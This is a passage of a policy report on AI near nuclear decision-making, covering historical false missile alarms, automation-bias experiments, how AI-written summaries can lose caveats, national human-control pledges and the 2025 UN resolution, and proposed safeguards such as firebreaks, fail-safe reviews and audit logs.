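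People further from the sensors had less reason to doubt the warnings. A military assistant woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, with a call reporting about 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski believed the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, and was convinced that the United States had to hit back. A minute before he intended to call Carter, he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates these calls to November 1979 and Kimball (2019) to 3 June 1980. The hour and the number of missiles fit June better, but the cause given in the original account, an exercise tape, fits November.

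Whichever date is right, the officers at the consoles could see that the sensor readings were blank, while Brzezinski had only the totals. An official who reads an AI system's summary of a crisis is in the same position unless they can also check the raw reports.

Engineers could fix particular faults in the warning system but could not eliminate false events. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, describes a separate test site that should keep simulated attacks out of the live system. In 1985, GAO found that false events were still occurring.

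### Petrov's decision, September 1983

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought this was probably a false alarm and did not report an attack. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) explains that Petrov knew the system was new and relatively untested, and doubted that the United States would attack with only five missiles. Sunlight passing through clouds had triggered the false alarm. As in the American cases, a real missile would have taken about half an hour to arrive, and Soviet leaders would have needed some of that time to decide what to do.

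Petrov was right, but his argument about the number of missiles assumed that the other side would not do something that made little sense. Sherman Kent's analysts made a similar assumption about Cuba and were wrong. Petrov's argument would not have helped in November 1979, when the false warning showed an attack large enough to make sense. Checking the warning against separate sensors would have worked regardless of how many missiles appeared on the screen.

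### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft in separate accidents, killing three people. Messmer points out that human operators were in the loop. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents to a combination of human and machine failures, including errors in tracking aircraft and in telling friends from enemies, and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

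The people in all these cases could overrule a machine, but the Patriot crews had much less time. A crew that thinks a missile is coming may have only seconds, and the practice of relying on the automated settings made it easier to go along with the machine. The NORAD officers had several minutes and could check separate sensors, and they would have had to persuade the president before anyone launched a nuclear weapon. It is therefore hard to predict from the warning cases how well a person would correct a machine under the conditions the Patriot crews faced.

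Both records are also biased samples. If officers had believed a false warning and started a nuclear war, there might be no historians to write about it, so the famous false alarms all ended well. Suppose people recognise 90 per cent of such alarms as false. They would still have a 66 per cent chance of recognising four in a row, and the survivors would see a perfect record. The record of Patriot accidents, like that of intelligence failures, has the opposite bias, because a crew that correctly ignores its screen rarely makes the news.

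Some nuclear alarms also stay secret. The public did not know about a six-second false warning on 28 May 1980 until the National Security Archive published a memorandum that mentions it. The Archive cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, who argues that the same false alarms could have turned out worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension.

### Why most attack alarms are false

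Even a very accurate alarm will usually be wrong if real attacks are rare enough. Suppose an attack is under way in 1 of every 100,000 assessments. A warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 assessments when there is no attack. Over 10 million assessments, it would detect about 99 of 100 attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1 per cent of its alarms would be real.

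The table shows how a second sensor, equally accurate and with independent errors, would change the estimated probability of an attack. It also covers a serious crisis, assuming a 1 in 100 chance of an attack before any alarm.

| Evidence | Calm period | Serious crisis |
|---|---|---|
| First alarm only | 1% | 91% |
| Second sensor also detects an attack | 91% | 99.99% |
| Second sensor detects nothing | 0.01% | 9% |

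In a calm period, a second sensor that shows nothing almost rules out an attack, as it did in 1979 and 1980. In a crisis, it would still leave a 9 per cent chance of an attack, which is far too high to ignore. The second sensor also helps only if it does not share the first one's fault, so two screens fed by the same computer count as one piece of evidence.

The real warning system produced many more alarms than attacks. Hart and Goldwater count 147 conferences about possible threats to North America between January 1979 and June 1980, besides 3,703 routine ones. Only four led to the next stage, which brought in more senior officers, and none led to the final stage, which would have included the president. Brown (1980) explains in *False Missile Alerts* that Soviet tests alone accounted for about 50 to 60 launches a year, which duty officers usually dismissed quickly because the missiles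 were heading in a harmless direction. These counts cannot show exactly how rare real attacks are, because even if 1 per cent of such alarms were real, there would be a 23 per cent chance that all 147 were false.

AI could reduce the number of false alarms. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that judges whether an object is a missile from its speed, shape and altitude, and suggests that AI could also detect faulty sensors. But if such software made false alarms ten times rarer in the example, 91 per cent of alarms in a calm period would still be false. Officers would also get less practice at doubting alarms. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of research in which people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

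The opposite danger is that officers get so used to false alarms that they dismiss a real one. Brown told Carter he was determined to prevent this, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

### Experiments with AI advice

Experiments can include failures that are missing from nuclear history. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants saw a picture of an aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

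People who knew least about AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent for people with some background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as evidence that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But these figures cover every time people followed the advice, including when they rightly changed a wrong answer, so they don't measure how often people trusted it too much.

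Kahn and colleagues came closer to measuring automation bias itself when they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. They reported these results for the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture.

| Group | Followed wrong AI advice | Rejected right AI advice |
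|---|---|---|
| West Point cadets | 3.9% | 44.4% |
| Similar members of the public | 9.0% | 45.1% |

These percentages are shares of all rounds counted, including those with correct advice. Kahn and colleagues also looked only at rounds with wrong advice and, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores, found that the cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and the public 18 per cent.

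The reported rate at which people rejected good advice is probably much too high. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, but their totals suggest otherwise. The 702 participants each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so people should have received AI advice in about 1,560 easier rounds. The paper's count is 1,592, so it seems to include nearly all of them. Many of the "rejections" would then be people who answered correctly at first and kept their answer when the AI agreed.

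The gap between cadets and the public is better evidence, but military training may not have caused it. In practice, the cadets had identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly. The public had managed 52 per cent, barely better than guessing, so they had more reason to listen to an adviser. The surveys were also done in different years, 2022 and 2025, and people's experience of AI changed a good deal in between.

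Both experiments required participants to answer before they saw the advice. This may have made them more independent of it than an officer who first learns of an attack from a machine. The experiments also couldn't test whether people overlook a danger because the machine raises no alarm. The cadets, who were the participants most like serving officers, received only a recommendation, without the kind of explanation a language model can give.

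### Threats that a machine would carry out

People may also react differently when an adversary hands a decision to a machine. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, asked whether automation makes a nuclear threat more convincing. In the published version, *Delegating Destruction* (2026), participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030 in which Vladimir Putin threatens to use a nuclear weapon if NATO responds with missiles or strike aircraft. In one scenario Putin would make the final decision, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically.

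Among 800 members of the British public, the automated threat raised respondents' estimates of the chance of Russian nuclear use by 12.3 percentage points. It also raised the share who strongly opposed defying the threat from 10.9 to 20 per cent. A second survey of about 1,060 people used milder wording that left out the statement that a computer would make the final decision. Respondents still found the threat more believable when it was automated, but the effect on support for defying it was too small to distinguish from chance.

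The researchers then showed both versions to 117 British members of Parliament. The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent in each case, but were about nine points less willing to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less certain of their estimates for the automated system, or thought backing down would be easier to explain to voters.

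A leader could therefore gain some bargaining power by giving up control, which is a worrying incentive. But participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the automatic system was switched on. A real government would struggle to prove this, and its opponents might suspect someone could still switch the system off.

### How a language model could mislead a team

The experiments used short recommendations, but a language model can also supply persuasive reasons. In June 1980, the numbers on the screens looked wrong because they changed at random. A language model that received the same numbers might have described them as a small submarine attack followed by a large land-based one. That could accurately summarise the screens, but it would leave out the random changes, which were one of the clues that made the officers suspicious. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting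 that explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or too hard to follow. They report that the best designs make people check the machine's output for themselves.

In the harder rounds of Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, with less time or less visible aircraft, people changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often. The effect is small, and the design can't separate the effect of time pressure from that of poor visibility. A crisis team would have a harder job than these participants. If it has ten minutes and each claim takes four minutes to check, it can check only two claims in a page of analysis that may contain a dozen.

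A team that shares one model also loses some of the benefit of having several advisers. Suppose five officials each have a 20 per cent chance of misreading an event. If their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong about 6 per cent of the time. If all five rely on the same AI summary, and it is wrong 20 per cent of the time, the majority will be wrong 20 per cent of the time. Their agreement could also make them more confident. If they each asked the model separately, they might get different answers, as the CSIS benchmark showed, but those answers could still share the same mistaken assumption. A single score from a program such as VRYAN creates a similar problem when everyone starts from it.

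Governments often propose to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person reviews the machine's output before anyone acts on it. Whether this helps depends on how often the reviewer overrules the machine when it is right, as well as when it is wrong. Suppose the machine makes the wrong choice between two options 10 per cent of the time, and the reviewer corrects nine in ten of those errors. If the reviewer also overrules 5 per cent of the machine's correct choices, the final error rate is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 5.5 per cent. If the reviewer overrules 15 per cent of them, the final error rate is 14.5 per cent, which is higher than the machine's 10 per cent without review.

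Believing a false nuclear alarm can be far worse than doubting a real one. A country with missiles on hidden submarines can still retaliate if its leaders doubt a real alarm for half an hour, but it could start a nuclear war by acting on a false one. A reviewer who is too sceptical may therefore be safer than one who is more accurate overall. This assumes that the reviewer has time and separate information, without which they can only guess whether the machine is right. NTI (2025) reports similar concerns from its scientific advisers, who think that keeping a human in the loop may be necessary but not sufficient.

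### Overconfident leaders

Leaders without AI advice also make serious mistakes. People are overconfident when they are more confident than accurate, as when a student expects full marks and gets 90 per cent. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, a review of psychological research, reports that overconfident players in simulated wars were more likely to attack. According to the review, weather forecasters are good at predicting rain because they make frequent forecasts and soon learn whether they were right. Leaders get almost no such practice with nuclear crises. Overconfident people also tend to neglect base rates, so a leader might respond to an alarm with a 1 per cent chance of being real as if it were nearly certain.

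Warnings from advisers do not always help. Some former officials told Messmer and colleagues that senior decision-makers had resisted training because they thought they didn't need it. The problem may be worse for authoritarian leaders, who often choose advisers for loyalty and whose advisers may be afraid to disagree. Fear of losing a job would not stop a model from producing advice that contradicts a leader, but the model's owner could adjust it until it produced the advice they wanted.

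These findings weaken the case for relying on a leader's unaided judgement, but they don't show that AI advice would improve it. People look for information that supports what they already believe, so an overconfident leader who favours an attack may accept a model's analysis when it supports one and dismiss it as unreliable when it doesn't. That leader would show both automation bias and algorithm aversion, and the advice would affect only how certain they felt.

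The same review recommends that people deliberately consider why they might be wrong. A language model could help by listing reasons to doubt a warning, or ways a planned response could fail. This would be safer than asking the model for a verdict, because a weak item would only waste a minute, while a wrong verdict could start a war. In Brzezinski's case, the most useful item would have been to ask whether any satellite or radar had detected the missiles.

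## Where governments use AI near nuclear decisions, and the limits they have set

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed governments have promised that people will stay in control of nuclear weapons. Militaries and intelligence agencies are adopting AI for analysis, planning and missile warning, where it can influence what leaders know and which options they see. The promises cover only part of that influence, and they barely address decisions about treaties.

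### What is in use, planned or reported

Richard Correll, who commands US nuclear forces, told Congress in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to Strategic Command's mission and helped it interpret large streams of data (quoted in Kimball, 2026, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*). That description could apply to anything from maintenance records to missile warning.

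The table lists this and other American systems by how much is public about them.

| System | Purpose | Public status |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic Command's data analysis | Interpreting large streams of data | In use, for unspecified tasks |
| StateChat, the State Department's assistant | Drafting, translating and summarising | In use |
| Thunderforge | Military planning and wargaming | Contract announced in March 2025 |
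| The CIA's simulated leaders | Letting analysts question virtual foreign leaders | Reported by the *New York Times* in January 2025 |
| Missile-tracking software for the Space Force | Removing false missile tracks | In development in 2024 |
| Defense Innovation Unit's threat-analysis project | Combining satellite, radar and other intelligence | Plans announced by September 2026 |

The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, hired Scale AI to build Thunderforge, which combines language models with simulations to help staff plan campaigns. Its first intended users were the commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe, which would fight any war with China or Russia. Scale AI also helped to build the CSIS benchmark, in which models often gave different answers to the same question.

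The CIA can give its simulated leaders secret reports that the designers of HCSS's ARENA did not have. Outsiders still can't judge whether a simulated president answers as the real one would.

Agahi describes the last two projects in the table. Early-warning systems already track launches partly automatically, and people interpret the results. Neither project is evidence that officers now rely on AI during a nuclear alert. But Kimball points out that the Pentagon plans to join its nuclear and conventional command systems, so software bought for conventional war could supply information for a nuclear decision.

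The Chinese and Russian governments publish much less about their systems. The Arms Control Association believes that both militaries, like the American one, are racing to add AI to nuclear command and control. Other nuclear powers often publicly present AI as an aid to human decision-makers, according to War on the Rocks, an American defence website. That description is broad enough to cover both a translation program and a system that recommends nuclear targets.

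### How a machine's summary could reach a president

An AI system can affect a nuclear decision without having launch authority. Lavrov, for example, said in February that Russia would stay within the old warhead limits for as long as the United States did. Suppose a model shortens this to "Russia will stay within the limits", and an analyst misses the dropped condition and puts the sentence in a daily report. A planning tool then uses the report to list options for the American arsenal. Adding warheads now seems unlikely to prompt a Russian increase, because Russia appears committed to restraint whatever the United States does. Staff narrow the list to three options for the president's briefing, including that one. The president chooses it, and Russia adds warheads too.

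People approved every step in this example. A promise about the use of nuclear weapons would not have applied, because the decision was about how many to deploy.

Human staff also lose important caveats. If the summary, the list of options and the briefing each keep a caveat 80 per cent of the time, it reaches the president 51 per cent of the time (0.8³). Using one model for all three steps could make the loss harder to notice, because the documents would agree with one another.

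A similar process could happen within minutes during a crisis. Kimball describes "adaptive targeting", in which software would devise a menu of nuclear and non-nuclear responses to an attack. The president would still choose, but would have little time to think of options not on the menu, such as waiting for a second sensor or calling Moscow.

### What the promises cover

The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the official statements. Israel and North Korea are the only nuclear-armed states without one. The table gives the most relevant wording for the other seven.

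| Government | What it promises or supports | Does the wording cover advice? |
|---|---|---|
| United States (2026) | A human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | Yes |
| Britain and France (2022, with the United States) | Human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Yes, if the action is "critical" |
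| Pakistan (2024) | A summit document with nearly the same wording | Yes, if the action is "critical" |
| China (2024, with the United States) | Human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
| Russia (2026) | A "decisive role" for human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons | Unclear |
| India (2026) | Human control of "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | Unclear |

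The word "informing" means four governments have accepted that human control should begin before the launch order, since warnings, intelligence summaries and lists of options all inform a president's decision. This fits the older practice of keeping a human in the loop. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* explains that, besides deciding whether to launch, people were expected to check the information from nuclear command systems and deal with technical faults. The NORAD officers did this checking in 1979 and 1980.

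But a human in the loop may do very little. An officer who spends ten seconds on a machine's summary before forwarding it is arguably in the loop, and so is one who spends an hour comparing it with the original reports. Governments have not agreed on a definition that distinguishes the two. Russia has opposed putting the phrase "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that it has no clear meaning in international law. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025) concludes that the lack of shared definitions is holding back international discussion.

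The Indian and Russian statements are vague but may cover more than nuclear use. Read literally, "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" could include whether to build more or sign a treaty. The American, British, French and Chinese promises in the table cover only use, so they would not apply to the Lavrov example.

US law covers less than the executive branch has promised. In Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in executing the president's decisions on nuclear use. The section does not cover the advice given before the president decides, which the executive branch's policy includes through the word "informing". A later president could drop that word without contradicting Section 1638.

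Diplomats have removed similar language before. According to Kimball, the draft of a 2023 American declaration on military AI referred to human control over actions critical to informing nuclear decisions, but the current version doesn't.

### The US-China statements

The November 2024 statement followed a year of slow diplomacy. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) reports that the two governments agreed in November 2023 that they needed to discuss AI, and sent officials to Geneva six months later. Those talks had produced little by the time Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in the statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two leaders also said military AI should be developed carefully, but they set no rules for systems that advise leaders.

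Trump and Xi returned to the subject in September 2026. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) compares the two governments' accounts of their meeting. The Chinese account includes the principle that "AI must be kept under human control", a phrase that does not mention nuclear weapons. The American account announces a dialogue on what the Trump administration calls "super intelligence" and a channel for reporting incidents. Lonergan points out that these arrangements include no verification or enforcement and would not limit what either country develops.

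After further talks in November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that the published statements did not include this agreement. If Bessent described it correctly, the agreement goes further than the 2024 statement, because it could also cover decisions based on a machine's advice. Without a text, it is unclear whether a person choosing from a machine-written list would count as being involved.

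### The UN resolution

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on AI in nuclear command. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. Those systems include the satellites and software that warn of an attack, so the demand covers more than the launch decision. It would not cover a foreign ministry's AI assistant or a planning tool outside nuclear command.

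The resolution mentions invented or misleading AI outputs only in its preamble, which explains members' concerns but does not ask governments to act. Its operative paragraphs urge nuclear-armed states to publish policies and, where security allows, tell others how they carry them out. Assembly resolutions of this kind are not legally binding.

The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) report in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear-armed state either voted against or abstained, so the other three, China, India and Pakistan, abstained.

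Four of the six nuclear-armed opponents had promised some form of human control or soon would, so they may have objected more to outside scrutiny than to the principle. American diplomats gave a similar reason for opposing a companion resolution on military AI in general, saying it risked leading to "a global governance regime" with central control over the technology (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

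On 4 December 2026 the 75 countries in the treaty banning nuclear weapons repeated the call for human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference (Lederer, 2026, *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*), so the countries making the strongest demand have no nuclear command systems of their own to change.

### The arguments for using AI

Military commanders are the main official advocates of using AI near nuclear decisions. Anthony Cotton, who led Strategic Command before Correll, said in 2024 that AI would provide "decision advantage" and strengthen deterrence. He also cited automatic data collection, quicker processing and faster sharing with allies. Peters (2026), in *AI in the nuclear fight?*, argues that AI could help officials to "understand escalation pathways", but that computers must not decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

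Agahi argues more specifically that software could improve warning by comparing the heat of a suspected launch with recordings of earlier launches, or by detecting abnormal sensor readings. In June 1980, such a program might have caught the zeros that were randomly turning into twos. Engineers can test it on thousands of simulated faults and count how many it catches, but they can't test a list of policy options this way because nobody has a complete list to compare it with.

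Faster analysis helps only if leaders keep the time it saves. Suppose a president has ten minutes to respond to a warning and analysis takes six of them. If AI cuts the analysis to two minutes, the president has eight minutes to think instead of four. But if military planners then shorten the whole procedure to six minutes, the president again has only four. Kimball warns that AI may appeal to commanders partly because it allows a faster pace of operations, which would use up the time saved.

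### The arguments for restraint

Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, calls for precaution in the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. He argues that no current model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis, and that exercises and wargames are necessary but insufficient. He also warns that AI may give leaders "false confidence" by combining separate sources into one coherent picture. Language models have improved considerably since he wrote in September 2025, but their better-written output could increase that danger if the underlying reports are still incomplete.

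The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, adds that people can't observe how a system reaches its conclusions, so a false warning may look accurate. Agahi, writing for the same group, cites the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 as a sign of the danger of relying on AI without checking the intelligence behind it. The strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The US military was using AI to identify targets in that war, but that alone does not establish that AI caused the mistake. Commanders can correct their procedures after a mistaken conventional strike, but they might not be able to after a nuclear one.

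Some risks would remain even if the software made no mistakes and governments kept a human in the loop. Kimball fears that AI will help countries track one another's submarines and mobile missiles, which would reduce crisis stability and give governments a reason to build more weapons.

Advocates and critics mostly agree that people should make the launch decision, but they disagree about using AI in the work that comes before it. The case for using AI to find a faulty sensor is stronger than the case for using it to write a president's options.

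### What the 2026 proposals would change

The Arms Control Association wants nuclear-armed states to commit to human control, ideally in a binding agreement, and to discuss "firebreaks", automatic blocks in command systems that would stop AI from taking steps towards nuclear use without human approval. Kimball would also keep software that helps with warning physically separate from launch systems, and would ban AI from choosing nuclear targets. Governments would report regularly to a standing group of experts on the AI tools in their command systems.

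The association and two partners are working on more detailed measures, according to the European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks*. They plan to draw up a list of policy options and test it in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls instead for every nuclear-armed country to conduct a "fail-safe review", in which a government examines its own forces and command systems for ways an accident, a false warning or an intruder could lead to nuclear use. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) includes military decision support among the uses that need independent review, audit logs and tests of how people work with the system. An audit log records users' questions and the system's answers, so investigators could trace the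 missing condition in the Lavrov example back to the original summary.

American and Chinese security experts worry that leaders could have only minutes to respond if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network (Baptista and Chen, 2026, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*). Their proposals for incidents between the two countries include declaring nuclear systems off limits, keeping people in control of major cyberattacks, and opening a hotline (The Jerusalem Post, *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*).

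The table shows how far the main measures would limit advice, and what another government could check.

| Measure | Would it limit AI advice? | What another state could check |
|---|---|---|
| Separating warning software from launch systems | No | Very little without access to secret systems |
| Banning AI from choosing nuclear targets | Yes, on targeting | Almost nothing |
| Reporting to a group of experts | Not by itself | That a report arrived, but not that it was complete |
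| National fail-safe reviews | Yes, if they include advisory tools | Only what the government publishes |
| Independent review, audit logs and user tests | Yes | Very little unless the government shares the results |
| A hotline for AI incidents | No | Whether the line works |

Kimball's proposed freeze on strategic launchers would be much easier to verify. By his count, the United States and Russia each have fewer than 800 launchers, China has about 550 including empty silos, and Britain and France have about 96 between them. Other governments can monitor these mainly from a distance, for example by photographing new silos from satellites. Satellites can't show whether a language model wrote part of a briefing. Inspectors could search computers for the model, but officials could remove it before an inspection and reinstall it afterwards.

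Perry World House is more hopeful about agreements on AI and nuclear weapons. It has begun a project to find measures that both Washington and Beijing might accept. Its researchers argue that militaries absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement would not become outdated as fast as AI models do. They add that much of the technology is commercial, so an agreement could refer to public standards and tests without exposing secret programmes.

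Public tests would give the two governments something specific to discuss, but passing them would not prove that the militaries were using the tested model. Militaries may also replace the model in an existing tool much faster than they adopt a new tool. An agreement would last longer if it required new tests after every model change instead of approving one version.

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) prefer a modest exchange of technical practices to an arms-control deal. They want senior officials to attend with technical experts, partly because the Geneva talks stalled in 2024. Lonergan compares the new US-China arrangements to the voluntary confidence-building measures of the Cold War. Kimball considers national policies inadequate because governments can change them, and wants enforceable bans. A ban would set a clearer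 standard, but each side would have to trust the other to obey it where compliance could not be checked.

Governments can adopt some of these measures without trusting their rivals. If the United States requires its analysts to attach the original sentence to every machine-written summary, an American president is less likely to misread a Russian offer, whether or not Russia does the same. Refusing to use AI for nuclear targeting is harder without trust, because a government that thinks its rival is cheating may fear falling behind.
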